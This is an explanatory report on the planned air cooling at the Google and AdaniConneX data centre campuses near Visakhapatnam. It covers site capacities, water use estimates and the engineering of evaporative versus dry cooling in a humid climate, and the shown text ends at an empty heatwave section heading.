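# Air cooling at the AdaniConneX and Google data centres in Visakhapatnam

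## The Visakhapatnam campuses and what was said about cooling

Visakhapatnam, or Vizag, is a port city of about 2.5 million people in Andhra Pradesh, a state on India's south-east coast. Google and the Adani Group, an Indian conglomerate, are building three data centre campuses in and around the city for AI computing. Almost all the electricity that a data centre's computers draw turns into heat, which the operator has to remove from the building. One common method is evaporative cooling, in which water evaporates, usually in a cooling tower, and the vapour carries the heat away. This method is awkward in Vizag because the city often rations water, as Reuters reported in *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (AsiaOne, 2026).

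On 18 October 2026 the Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, reported that the campuses would use air cooling and very little freshwater. The longest copy of its report is Business Standard's *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, limit freshwater use* (2026). Air cooling releases a building's heat to the outdoor air through dry coils and fans, without evaporating water. The term covers only this last step, so operators may still pump liquid past the processors in a closed loop.

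### The partners

Google and Adani Enterprises, the Adani Group's main listed company, announced the project on 14 October 2025. The Adani Group (2025) put the investment at about $15 billion from 2026 to 2030, for data centres, undersea cables and clean energy. Adani is taking part through AdaniConneX, a joint venture that Adani Enterprises and the data centre operator EdgeConneX own equally. Officials laid the foundation stone at Tarluvada, a village north of Visakhapatnam, on 28 April 2026, and Google plans to open the hub in 2028.

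The third partner is Bharti Airtel, a telecoms company, which takes part mainly through its data centre business, Nxtra. Baxtel's *Google Launches $15bn Data Center Build in India* describes AdaniConneX and Nxtra as jointly leading construction of the buildings and supporting infrastructure. PTI described Airtel's investment more narrowly, as fibre networks and a landing station for undersea cables at Rambilli, on the coast south of Vizag.

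Press releases leave out who holds the land for the campuses. AdaniConneX, the company named in headlines about cooling, neither received the land nor holds the environmental permits. Google works in Andhra Pradesh through a subsidiary, Raiden Infotech India, which gave the state government a list of "notified partners" that included AdaniConneX, several Airtel companies and another Adani company, Adani Infra (India). Raiden asked the state to allot all the land to Adani Infra. The state agreed in an order of 2 December 2025, according to Telangana Today's *Andhra govt allots 480 acres for Adani-Google AI data Centre in Visakhapatnam* (2025). Adani Infra then set up a wholly owned project company for each of the three sites, and these companies hold the environmental clearances that large projects need under India's Environment Impact Assessment Notification of 2006.

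### Three sites, and one gigawatt or two and a half

The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). PTI described the campuses as part of a development of "about 1 gigawatt". Rajshekhar (2026), in *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres*, put the combined capacity of the three sites at 2.5 GW. That would be more than India's total data centre capacity in 2025, which Rajshekhar gives as 2.2 GW. Mongabay India's *India bets on data centres even as water, energy use concerns mount* (2026) gives the 2025 total as about 1.5 GW.

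The smaller figure dates from October 2025, when Google announced a gigawatt-scale project. The state allotted the first 480 acres for 1 GW. But The News Minute's *Vizag Google Adani AI data centre* reports that when the project companies for Tarluvada and Rambilli applied for clearance on 9 April 2026, each proposed a 1 GW data centre. *Oppose Setting up of 6.5 GW AI Data Centers in Visakhapatnam*, by the campaign group Stop Dirty Data Centers, lists another 512 MW for the site at Adavivaram and Mudasarlova, on the edge of the city. The group's list draws on public announcements and company disclosures. The three figures sum to 2,512 MW, which matches Rajshekhar's total.

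| Site | Where it lies | Land (acres) | Capacity | Project company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tarluvada | About 30 km north of Vizag | 266.6 | 1 GW | Vizag Mega Data Center Park Limited |
| Rambilli | Near the coast, some 50 km to the south, in Anakapalli district | 174.8 | 1 GW | Vizag Rambilli Data Center Park Limited |
| Adavivaram-Mudasarlova | Western edge of Vizag, across the road from the Mudasarlova reservoir | 165.4 | 512 MW | Vizag Hyperscale Data Center Park Limited |

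*Land and capacity from Stop Dirty Data Centers, locations mainly from Rajshekhar, company names from The News Minute.*

The acreages add up to 606.8, slightly more than the 601.4 acres that The News Minute reported in April. The difference probably comes from the Adavivaram-Mudasarlova site, which The News Minute's *HRF challenges legality of Adani Google Vizag data centre, demands immediate stop* described as 160 acres. Using that figure makes the total exactly 601.4. Deccan Chronicle's *AP Government Okays Lease of Land in Vizag* reports that the state has since approved a lease of another 5.84 acres of municipal land at the site.

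Google does not disclose power figures for individual sites, and its usual phrase, "gigawatt-scale", fits either total. The News Minute's figures are also inconsistent. *Nara Lokesh defends data centres, says can't compare US and India*, from June, gives a combined 1 GW for two parks that the outlet had listed in April at 1 GW each.

In their applications, the companies put the combined power demand of Tarluvada and Rambilli at about 1,626 MW, with diesel generators for another 971.5 MW as backup. Dividing the demand by the power usage effectiveness (PUE) gives a rough estimate of computing capacity. PUE is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so at a PUE of 1.3, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.3 kilowatt-hours for cooling and other overheads. Mongabay India gives the general range as 1 to 2, and Sharad Agarwal, chief executive of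 the Indian data centre operator Sify, told it that Indian sites are heading close to 1.3. At that ratio, 1,626 MW would run about 1,250 MW of computing, and two parks with a full gigawatt of computing each would need 2,600 MW.

The "1 GW" on each application is therefore probably a nominal or eventual size, and PTI's "about 1 gigawatt" may describe what the companies mean to build first. This is an inference from a single ratio, and no company has confirmed it. Because of this uncertainty about size, any estimate of the campuses' heat, electricity or water can be off by a factor of two even if its assumptions about cooling are correct.

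### Units of water

Officials and companies in Andhra Pradesh measure water in three units. Project applications use kilolitres, or thousands of litres, a day (KLD). City supply figures use millions of litres a day (MLD). Figures for rivers and large allocations use thousand million cubic feet (TMC), and one TMC is about 28.3 billion litres. KLD and MLD are rates, while a TMC is a volume, so comparing them requires a time period. One TMC spread over a year is about 78 MLD.

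In their applications, the companies for Tarluvada and Rambilli requested a combined 501 KLD of water, of which 446 KLD was freshwater and 55 KLD was recycled. The freshwater is 0.446 MLD, or less than 0.006 TMC a year. Correct figures for the same campus can seem to conflict when a minister uses TMC and an engineer uses KLD.

Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a source. Consumption is the part that the user does not return, typically because it has evaporated. A power station that returns most of the river water it draws withdraws much more than it consumes. At the Vizag campuses, the two quantities should be nearly equal. The companies expect about 172 KLD of wastewater from Tarluvada and Rambilli, which they propose to treat and use for flushing toilets and watering gardens, so hardly any of it would return to a river or reservoir.

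Nxtra's 2025 sustainability report gives its water consumption as 216,357 kilolitres, according to Down To Earth's *India's digital thirst*. AdaniConneX publishes no such report of its own. Its parent, Adani Enterprises, reports water withdrawal rather than consumption, in a single figure that covers data centres, mines, airports and roads. It is therefore impossible to tell from these two disclosures which company's data centres use more water.

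Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Mongabay India gives a range from zero to over 2.5. A campus that runs 1 GW of computing continuously uses 24 million kilowatt-hours a day, so each litre per kilowatt-hour adds 24 MLD to its water use. Stop Dirty Data Centers assumed one litre per kilowatt-hour when it estimated that 8 GW of planned data centres around Vizag would need about 200 MLD. The state government's estimate for water-cooled data centres is 3.25 TMC for 6.5 GW. If that is a yearly figure and all the capacity runs computers continuously, it works out at about 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is higher than the campaigners' assumption.

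### How the cooling plan became public

Neither partner initially named a cooling method. The Adani Group's October 2025 announcement covered transmission lines, clean energy and storage. In its post on the groundbreaking, Google acknowledged "hydrological stress" near the campuses and promised a watershed plan and drinking-water kiosks, but did not say how the buildings would be cooled.

Mongabay India emailed Google questions about its water plans in Andhra Pradesh and had received no answer when it published in May 2026. The state's data centre policy proposed cooling with seawater, but Mongabay India could not find out what mix of seawater and freshwater Tarluvada would use. On 1 June Nara Lokesh, the state's IT minister, suggested at a conference in Mumbai that the data centres would get some of the Godavari river water that flows into the sea.

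Google's first public statement on air cooling appears to be its promise, in a Reuters report of 6 August, of "advanced air cooling to protect vital local water resources". Adani did not respond to Reuters' questions. On 10 August the Hindustan Times quoted Alexander Smith, who heads Google's infrastructure and energy work in the Asia-Pacific region (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *India*, 2026). Smith said that Google had commissioned independent audits of ecology, watershed and noise during planning, and that the findings had informed its decision to use air cooling.

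The state government's water estimate did not at first allow for air cooling. Lokesh told the state assembly that 6.5 GW of data centres would need around 3 TMC of water a year on current technology, Deccan Chronicle's *Misinformation Being Spread On Vizag Data Centres* reported. According to The South First's *Andhra minister Nara Lokesh claims misinformation campaign against data centres*, he cited air cooling as one of the newer technologies that were reducing water use and said he had seen it at an Intel data centre in Palo Alto. By September the state had revised its estimate. KS Viswanathan, its director of information and public relations, expected the remaining data centres to need about 2 TMC, with Google "switching to air-cooling" and Reliance, another developer in the area, planning a desalination plant. The quoted words are a paraphrase of his reply in The News Minute's *At Vizag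 people's convention on AI data centres*.

On 11 October, Smith told Agence France-Presse (AFP) that Google's water assessment had "pointed to pressure on the local watershed" and that this "shaped our choice of cooling configuration from the outset" (The New Indian Express, *Power, water, jobs*, 2026). This seems inconsistent with the word "switching", which suggests a later change. Smith added that Google does these assessments 12 to 24 months before a project begins.

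The applications of April 2026 are the best evidence of whether Google planned on air cooling all along or changed course once residents began to protest, since the companies wrote them before the summer's demonstrations. Two gigawatts of computing with evaporative cooling, at one litre per kilowatt-hour, would need 48 MLD. The companies asked for 0.446 MLD of freshwater, about a hundredth of that. Either they already intended to do without evaporation, or they left the cooling water out. An omission is possible, because Gutta Rohith, an advocate with the Human Rights Forum, a civil rights group, complained to Mongabay India that the clearance for Tarluvada gives no amount for cooling. The low figure still somewhat favours Smith's version. Viswanathan may only have meant that the state had dropped Google from an estimate that treated every data centre as water-cooled.

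Smith did not describe the equipment in his published answers, so it is unclear what "advanced" adds to "air cooling". He also did not say whether the processors would have liquid cooling. He mentioned freshwater for "non-cooling facility needs", which Google intends to offset under a company-wide replenishment target, but gave no volume. Amazon gave more detail about its data centre in Thane, near Mumbai, which also faces protests. It told the Hindustan Times that it does not use water for cooling at any of its Indian data centres, and that its permit for the Thane site allows 0.01 MLD of water, for staff needs only.

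### The PTI report, claim by claim

PTI reported numbers and promises that Google had not given. It attributed them to "project details" and to unnamed "sources with knowledge of the matter", but did not say who wrote the details or whether they are public. The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026) carries the same PTI text, so it does not independently confirm them.

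PTI reported, citing both the project details and its sources, that the campuses would not use evaporative cooling. This is the best-supported claim in PTI's report, as Google had already said on the record that it would use air cooling. PTI named only two of the campuses, Mudasarlova and Tarluvada, but referred to "three sites" when discussing water. The third is presumably Rambilli.

Citing only the project details, PTI reported that the three sites together would use less freshwater than an Olympic swimming pool holds, which is about 2.5 million litres. PTI did not give a period, so the comparison cannot be checked as it stands. A pool a day is 365 times as much water as a pool a year. According to the sources, about 80 per cent of the freshwater would go to landscaping, kitchens and worker facilities, with recycling and reuse on site. They did not account for the other 20 per cent.

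PTI reported, without naming a source, that the data centres would get their water through dedicated industrial connections, not municipal lines. The state government made a similar promise to Reuters, saying they would use no water meant for rural or residential purposes. But according to The News Minute's account of the April clearances, the water for Tarluvada and Rambilli was to come from the state's Rural Water Supply and Sanitation Department. Unless the authorities have since changed the source, the clearances conflict with the government's promise.

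PTI reported, again without citing a source, a zero-discharge policy for domestic wastewater. A treatment plant on the site would clean the water for irrigation and toilet flushing. PTI attributed a more specific pledge to its unnamed sources, that no treated wastewater would enter the Mudasarlova reservoir. The applications for Tarluvada and Rambilli contain much the same plan for treatment and reuse. The policy covers only domestic wastewater, which comes from toilets, kitchens and the like, and not rain running off the construction site. Smith had told the Hindustan Times that Google was building in erosion and runoff controls for that.

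PTI quoted no one from AdaniConneX, and the company does not appear to have commented on cooling under its own name. The only executive who has publicly committed to air cooling works for Google, but companies owned by Adani Infra hold the clearances.

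## How evaporative cooling removes heat and uses water

In a large data centre, heat usually passes through three loops between the chips and the outdoor air. Only the outdoor loop normally loses much water, so the equipment outside the building largely determines how much water a site uses.

### From the chip to the outdoor air

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) traces the heat through each cooling loop in turn. The first loop runs through the server racks, where fans blow cool air over the chips or pumps push liquid through metal plates mounted on the processors (direct-to-chip liquid cooling). AI racks often need both. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that air still removes about 20 per cent or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks.

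A heat exchanger passes the heat from the racks to a second loop, which usually contains chilled water. This water flows to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that moves heat from the cold water to a warmer place. The chiller's compressor runs on electricity, which also becomes heat, so the chiller has to release more heat than the servers produce.

The third loop takes the heat outdoors. In a water-cooled design, it runs between the chiller and a cooling tower, where some of its water evaporates. In an air-cooled design, fans blow outdoor air over dry coils and no water evaporates. Some sites instead pump seawater or river water through a heat exchanger and return it, so they withdraw a lot of water but consume almost none.

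Liquid in the indoor loops recirculates with little loss. Two buildings with identical servers could therefore differ in water use by tens of millions of litres a day because of the cooling equipment outside them. The main exception is a building that draws outdoor air through wet pads or sprays and blows it directly over the servers, because the water evaporates into the air supply.

The term "air-cooled" can be confusing because engineers often use it for the first loop, to describe racks cooled by air rather than liquid. According to Masanet, the data centres that use the most water generally combine air-cooled racks, kept at low temperatures, with chillers and open cooling towers. A data centre can thus be "air-cooled" indoors and still use a great deal of water outdoors. Google's promise to save water in Vizag only makes sense if it refers to the outdoor step.

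### Inside a cooling tower

*WaterSense at Work* (2012), a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guide for large buildings, describes the process. Pumps lift the warm water to the top of the cooling tower, where it is sprayed or dripped over the fill, a material with a large surface area. Fans move air through the falling water. A small part of the water evaporates and carries heat away. The rest, now cooler, collects at the bottom and returns to the chiller.

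Evaporative cooling works because evaporation absorbs so much energy. Warming a litre of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 kilojoules, while evaporating it takes about 2,430. A cooling tower evaporates about 1 per cent of the water flowing through it for every 10°F (5.6°C) of cooling, according to an EPA rule of thumb.

A tower can also cool water below the temperature of the surrounding air, which a dry coil cannot do. Its limit is the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that water can reach by evaporating into that air. This is lower than the dry-bulb temperature, which an ordinary thermometer shows, unless the air is saturated with moisture.

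Some water leaves the tower as drift, small droplets that the moving air carries off. The EPA puts drift at 0.05 to 0.2 per cent of the flow, or below 0.005 per cent with modern baffles called drift eliminators. A properly run tower should lose no water to leaks or overflows.

Blowdown, in which operators drain some of the salty water from the tower and add fresh make-up water, is the largest water loss after evaporation. It is needed because evaporation leaves calcium, magnesium, chloride and silica behind, and fresh supplies bring in more, so the water in the tower becomes steadily saltier. Salts that become too concentrated form scale and corrode the metal.

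Cycles of concentration are the number of times saltier the tower water is than the make-up water. At five cycles, each litre of blowdown contains five times as much dissolved salt as a litre of make-up water. More cycles mean less blowdown, but saltier make-up water allows fewer cycles because it reaches a harmful concentration sooner. Many towers run at two to four cycles, and six or more may be possible, according to the US Department of Energy's *Best Management Practice #10*.

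### How much water a gigawatt of heat would take

The amount of evaporation follows from the energy needed to turn water into vapour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules (MJ), and evaporating a kilogram of water at 30°C takes about 2.43 MJ. If evaporation removes all the heat:

Evaporation per kWh of heat = 3.6 ÷ 2.43 ≈ 1.48 kg, or about 1.5 litres

EPA's rule of thumb gives nearly the same answer, about 1.55 litres.

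Make-up water has to replace both evaporation and blowdown. (Drift is small enough to leave out.) The salt entering with the make-up must also equal the salt leaving with the blowdown, or the tower would keep getting saltier. Since blowdown is C times as salty as make-up, where C is the cycles of concentration, the volume of make-up must be C times the volume of blowdown. Combining the two conditions gives:

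Blowdown = evaporation ÷ (C − 1)

Make-up = evaporation × C ÷ (C − 1)

One gigawatt of heat over a full day is 24 million kWh. Removing it by evaporation takes about 36 MLD of water. At five cycles of concentration, the operator would also drain about 9 MLD, bringing the make-up water to about 44 MLD.

| Cycles of concentration | Blowdown (MLD) | Make-up (MLD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 35.6 | 71.1 |
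| 3 | 17.8 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 47.4 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 44.4 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 42.7 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 39.5 |

*Calculated for 1 GW of heat over 24 hours, with 35.6 MLD of evaporation in every row.*

Going from three cycles to six reduces make-up water by 20 per cent, the same saving that EPA and the Department of Energy give. Both put the cut in blowdown at 50 per cent, while the formula gives 60. Going beyond six cycles saves little more, because water treatment does not reduce evaporation.

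At a PUE of 1.3, a site with 1 GW of computing turns up to 1.3 GW of electricity into heat. If all of that heat went through cooling towers at five cycles of concentration, they would need about 58 MLD of make-up water, or 2.4 litres per kWh of computing. This is an upper limit for that PUE, since some of the heat, such as that from outdoor transformers, never reaches the towers.

A speaker at a public discussion in Visakhapatnam's library said that a 1 GW water-cooled facility would use about 40 MLD, according to NYOOOZ's *Visakhapatnam data-centre debate puts water and power readiness in focus* (2026). That figure falls between the evaporation and the make-up at five cycles.

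By the same formula, the 0.446 million litres a day of freshwater that the project companies requested for Tarluvada and Rambilli would let cooling towers remove only about 10 MW of heat at five cycles of concentration.

### What operators report

Reported WUE ranges from almost zero to more than the basic estimate of evaporation. *A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres* (2026) lists values for 83 data centre entries. Dry sites with closed-loop liquid cooling used essentially no water, while evaporative sites typically reported up to 2.5 litres per kWh. Twenty-three entries were above 0.4 litres per kWh, the target for new data centres in the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact. Most of the values come from company reports, news and trade articles, and some are averages over a company's whole fleet, so the list is a better guide to the range than to the typical site.

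| Data centres | Litres per kWh of computing | MLD for 1 GW of computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry sites with closed-loop liquid cooling (*A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres*) | About 0 | About 0 |
| Microsoft, worldwide, year to June 2025 | 0.27 | 6.5 |
| Twelve large US operators, company averages, 2024 (Han and colleagues) | 0.06–1.36 | 1.4–33 |
| Microsoft, Arizona, undated | 1.63 | 39 |
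| Singapore, median, 2021 (Mayer Brown) | 2.2 | 53 |
| Evaporative sites (*A Review of Thermal Management in Modern Data Centres*) | Typically up to 2.5 | Up to 60 |

*The last column assumes that the computing runs at full power all day.*

Singapore is probably the most useful comparison for Vizag, because it is also hot and humid. Its regulator found that data centres there used a median of 2.2 litres of water per kWh in 2021, and wants to bring this down to 2.0 or less over ten years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Cooling towers account for up to 97 per cent of a data centre's water use there. Microsoft's own data centres in Singapore face the same climate, but the company has reported only 0.01 litres per kWh for them, less than 1/200 of the median. It must be releasing nearly all their heat without evaporating water on site.

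*The water use of data center workloads* (Lei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also ranks the type of cooling system above climate as a cause of differences in water use, including the water used to generate electricity. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives 0.09 to 1.80 litres per kWh for very large ("hyperscale") data centres and 1.99 to 4.00 for traditional evaporative systems. A tower that evaporates 1.5 litres per kWh would reach the top of that range if it ran at only two cycles in a building with a PUE of 1.4.

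### Why many sites use less than the physical estimate

Data centres can use less water over a year than the heat calculation suggests, mainly because many evaporate water only on hot days and use outdoor air alone in cool weather. Their peak use can therefore be far above their average. Han and colleagues found that a US data centre's highest daily water use is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. They estimate that towers for 100 MW of computing generally need a peak allocation of 1.9 to 9.5 MLD, and in hot climates possibly over 19. The heat calculation gives about 4.4 MLD for 100 MW of heat at five cycles, so the hot-climate figure must include a generous margin or other uses. Vizag has far less cool weather than most of the United States, so evaporative data centres there would save much less water by using outdoor air alone, and their annual use would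 be closer to the heat calculation.

Company averages also mix wet sites with dry ones. Microsoft's water use in Asia Pacific rose from 0.03 litres per kWh to 0.25 in one year, even as its global average fell. Microsoft does not explain the rise, but it could come from data centres newly added to the average, which includes only sites that have run for 12 months. Better operation makes less difference than the type of cooling. Microsoft reported a 23 per cent improvement in a year at its Phoenix data centres, but an improvement of that size would still leave an evaporative site using far more water than a dry one.

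Cooling towers remove only part of the heat by evaporation. The air leaves warmer as well as wetter, and warming it removes some of the heat without evaporating any water.

The last reason is that some operators calculate WUE from the water they withdraw and others from the water they consume, which excludes any blowdown sent to a sewage works. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres evaporate about 75 per cent of the water they withdraw. The make-up formula gives the same share at four cycles, so an operator whose tower withdraws 2.0 litres per kWh at that setting could correctly report a WUE of either 2.0 or 1.5.

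Koomey writes in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026) that published figures almost never separate reclaimed wastewater from drinking water. Seven of the twenty largest operators publish no WUE. Amazon Web Services, which funded the study, had the lowest WUE of those that do. Koomey reports full editorial independence, but the ranking relies on what the companies chose to publish.

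### The campaign's 200 MLD

At one litre per kWh, 8 GW of computing running all day would use 192 MLD, which Stop Dirty Data Centers seems to have rounded up to 200. Its capacity figures are slightly inconsistent, but not enough to change the result much. A note on sources mentions 8.7 GW, which would give 209 MLD, and the 8 GW in its project list includes a 100 MW Adani project marked as cancelled.

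One litre per kWh is too low for data centres that rely on cooling towers. Removing 8 GW of heat by evaporation would take about 284 million litres of water a day (MLD), and the towers would need about 356 MLD of make-up water at five cycles of concentration. At Singapore's median rate of water use, they would need about 420 MLD. The state's higher estimate for water-cooled data centres is closer to these figures.

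However, 200 MLD is probably too high as a forecast for the listed projects. It assumes that every project gets built, runs at full power day and night, and evaporates water. The three Google and Adani campuses make up about 2.5 GW of the total, and so about 60 MLD of the estimate. If they really evaporate no water, the same method gives around 130 MLD for the other projects. The group published the estimate as what the data centres "could" take, and it is, if anything, on the low side as a rough figure for what they would use if all were built with evaporative cooling.

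### "Closed-loop" cooling can still use a lot of water

Data centre companies often describe their cooling as closed-loop. Sharad Agarwal of Sify told Mongabay India that Indian data centres have been adopting closed-loop chillers for over a decade, and that in these "the water is filled only once". This is roughly true of the water between the racks and the chiller, apart from occasional flushing and topping up. A chiller described this way could still release its heat through either dry coils or a cooling tower.

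Masanet estimates that filling the chilled-water loop of a data centre with 100 MW of computing takes roughly 0.5 to 1.5 million litres. A cooling tower removing 100 MW of heat at five cycles of concentration would use that much water about every three to eight hours.

Meta's campus in Indiana uses a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water, but it will still require about 30 MLD when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*. Han and colleagues describe what appears to be the same site, without naming the company. They say the water is for evaporative cooling on the hottest days, and that the campus may be unable to run at full capacity until the supply is ready in 2031.

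Outdoor cooling equipment can consume water even when its cooling fluid circulates in a closed loop. Masanet gives the example of closed-circuit cooling towers, in which the fluid stays inside pipes while water sprayed over them evaporates. Some dry coolers also spray water to cool the incoming air in hot weather, which engineers call adiabatic assistance.

Google's public promise of "advanced air cooling" would be compatible with sprays of this kind, but PTI's report that the campuses will not use evaporative cooling would rule them out. If the April applications include all the cooling water, they support PTI's report, because even limited spraying takes a lot of water at this scale. Han and colleagues use an AI data centre in Wisconsin, a cold state, to illustrate a site that sprays for only a tenth of its computing load in summer. Its planned peak water use is about 2.6 MLD, nearly six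 times the freshwater that the companies requested for Tarluvada and Rambilli combined.

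## How air cooling works in a hot, humid city

Engineers often call a data centre "air-cooled" when air removes heat from the servers, but Google's promise is about how heat leaves the building. The Vizag campuses could therefore cool their chips with liquid and release the heat through dry coils outdoors. The common "air-cooled" designs in SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter anatomy part 2 cooling systems* instead use air to cool the servers and cooling towers to release the heat outside.

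Confusing the two meanings of "air cooling" can make evidence for Google's choice look like evidence against it. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, found that liquid cooling uses 25 to 56 per cent less cooling energy than air cooling. By "air cooling" they mean blowing air through the racks in a building with a water-cooled chiller. Some of the liquid-cooled designs release their heat through dry coils, which makes them air-cooled in Google's sense, and these used 25 to 50 per cent less cooling energy than the air-cooled racks at typical temperatures.

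### Liquid at the chip, air outside

Direct-to-chip liquid cooling can release heat outdoors through either a dry coil or a cooling tower. AI operators are moving to liquid because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of up to 130 kilowatts per rack in the next generation of AI data centres, nearly 19 times the 2021 level. Cooling a 130-kilowatt rack with a 12°C rise in coolant temperature would take about nine cubic metres of air a second, or about 2.6 litres of water a second.

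Google has cooled its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), with liquid since the third generation in 2018. If it installs recent TPUs in Visakhapatnam, it will almost certainly cool them with liquid there too. How well dry coils would work depends most on the temperature of the coolant, which Google has not disclosed.

Google has not defined "advanced air cooling" for this site, so the phrase could cover chillers with fans and dry coils, coils with no compressor, or a mixture. A PTI report in The New Indian Express uses the similarly broad "air-based cooling technology". These designs can all save the same amount of water on site, but they differ a lot in electricity use and somewhat in noise and heat.

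### Chillers, dry coolers and hybrids

An air-cooled chiller works like a very large household air conditioner. It moves heat from cool water to hotter outdoor air by making a refrigerant boil at a low temperature and condense at a high one:

1. In the evaporator, warm water from the building flows past cold liquid refrigerant. The refrigerant boils and takes heat from the water. To supply water at 20°C, it might boil at about 15°C.
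2. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which raises both its pressure and its temperature.
3. In the condenser, fans blow outdoor air over coils that contain the hot vapour. The refrigerant has to be hotter than the air to lose heat to it, so on a 36°C afternoon it might condense at about 50°C.
4. The liquid refrigerant passes through an expansion valve. Its pressure drops, it cools sharply and the cycle starts again.

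A chiller that removes 100 MW of heat with 25 MW of electricity has to release 125 MW of heat outdoors. When the outdoor air is hotter, the compressor has to raise the refrigerant's temperature further, so it needs more electricity for the same cooling.

A dry cooler has coils and fans but no compressor. Warm liquid from the building runs through the coils and gives up heat directly to the air. This can cool the liquid only to a few degrees above the dry-bulb temperature, so no dry cooler, however large, can supply liquid at 30°C on a 36°C afternoon.

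Hybrid systems use a dry cooler when the air is cool enough and run compressors only when it is not. When the air can remove only part of the heat, the liquid can pass through the dry cooler first, and the chiller then cools it by the last few degrees. Engineers call the hours without compressors "free cooling", although the fans and pumps still use electricity. Some hybrids have both kinds of coil in one chiller, while others have a separate dry cooler and chiller side by side.

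Another kind of hybrid cooler sprays water on hot days, though PTI's report would rule this out for Vizag. Zhang and colleagues tested how the temperature at which the sprays start affects water use. When the sprays ran at almost any temperature above freezing, the median annual water use across the simulated climates was 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. Starting them only above 30°C cut the median to 0.03 litres. The saving would be smaller in a city like Vizag, where the air is often above 30°C.

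### Whether Vizag's air is cool enough

How often the compressors would run depends mainly on how warm the liquid can be when it reaches the racks. For a simple calculation, it is reasonable to assume that the liquid would be 8°C warmer than the outdoor air when the compressors are off, allowing 6°C for the dry cooler and 2°C for the heat exchanger inside the building. Larger coils would narrow the gap but cost more.

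| Liquid supplied to the racks | Hottest air at which a dry cooler is enough | What this would mean in Vizag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20°C | 12°C | Compressors all year |
| 25°C | 17°C | Compressors nearly all year |
| 30°C | 22°C | Compressors except on cooler winter nights |
| 40°C | 32°C | Compressors on hot afternoons |
| 45°C | 37°C | Compressors mainly in heatwaves |

*Calculated with an 8°C gap between the outdoor air and the liquid. The last column is a judgement from the city's general climate, not a count of hours.*

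Afternoons in Vizag commonly reach the mid-thirties in the hottest months, and the air is humid for most of the year. A hot afternoon might have a dry-bulb temperature of about 36°C and a wet-bulb temperature of about 28°C. These are illustrative values for the coast, not the design temperatures that the project's engineers use. At these temperatures, a dry cooler would deliver liquid at 44°C, which is just cool enough for a 45°C loop but far too warm for a 25°C one.

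Chip makers are moving towards warmer cooling liquid. Zhang and colleagues give 20 to 45°C as the usual range for liquid-cooled servers, with 30°C as common practice, and report that Nvidia's Rubin chips can take water at up to 45°C. They simulated 57 cities in 19 climate zones to find how warm the liquid must be for compressors to stay off at least 99.5 per cent of the year. With dry coolers, 49°C was enough in every climate zone, and 45°C was enough over 77 per cent of the world's land. Among the individual cities, only Abu Dhabi needed more than 49°C, at 50°C.

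Their dry coolers seem to get closer to the air temperature than the 8°C gap allows, so their results are more favourable to dry cooling than the table's. By either estimate, a 45°C loop could run in Vizag with little help from compressors. Chips cooled with warm liquid draw slightly more power, because they leak more current as they heat up.

Even then, the campuses would probably need some chillers every day. Han and colleagues estimate that air still removes about a fifth of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks, and that air is usually about 25°C. For a gigawatt of computing, that is 200 MW of heat, which dry coolers alone could almost never handle in Vizag. The operator could let the server rooms run much hotter, but people work in them, and much of the ordinary networking and storage equipment is better suited to cooler air. The most likely design is therefore a hybrid, with dry coolers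 on a warm loop for the chips and air-cooled chillers for the rest. This is an inference from the physics and current practice, and Google has neither confirmed nor ruled out this design.

### Why humidity makes evaporation less useful

Water evaporates faster when the air around it holds less vapour. Air at 36°C with a wet-bulb temperature of 28°C has a relative humidity of about 55 per cent, while desert air at 42°C with a wet-bulb temperature of 21°C has a relative humidity of about 14 per cent. Water at 35°C has nearly twice as strong a tendency to evaporate into the desert air as into the more humid air.

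The table below compares the lowest liquid temperature that each kind of equipment could supply without a compressor. The calculation sets the water leaving a cooling tower at 5°C above the wet-bulb temperature, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, and adds 2°C for the indoor heat exchanger.

| Afternoon | Dry-bulb | Wet-bulb | From a cooling tower | From a dry cooler | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
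| Humid coast, hot day | 36°C | 28°C | 35°C | 44°C | 9°C |
| Humid coast, heatwave | 42°C | 28°C | 35°C | 50°C | 15°C |
| Desert | 42°C | 21°C | 28°C | 50°C | 22°C |

*Illustrative temperatures, with the same 8°C gap for dry coolers as before.*

An operator that doesn't use evaporation gives up 9°C of cooling on an ordinary hot day on the humid coast, compared with 22°C in the desert. Zhang and colleagues' simulation shows the same pattern across whole climates, with evaporative systems keeping their advantage over a wider range of liquid temperatures in dry regions than in humid ones. In this respect, Vizag suits air cooling better than Phoenix does, although Phoenix is also short of water.

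The benefit of a cooling tower also depends on how cool the liquid in the loop must be. If the racks need liquid at 25°C, neither a cooling tower nor a dry cooler in Vizag can supply it on a hot afternoon. Both designs then need chillers, and the tower only lets the chiller release its heat at a lower temperature. If the chips accept liquid at 45°C, both designs can do without compressors on most days, so there is little reason to evaporate water. A tower would save the most compressor hours at around 35 to 40°C.

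### What happens in a heatwave

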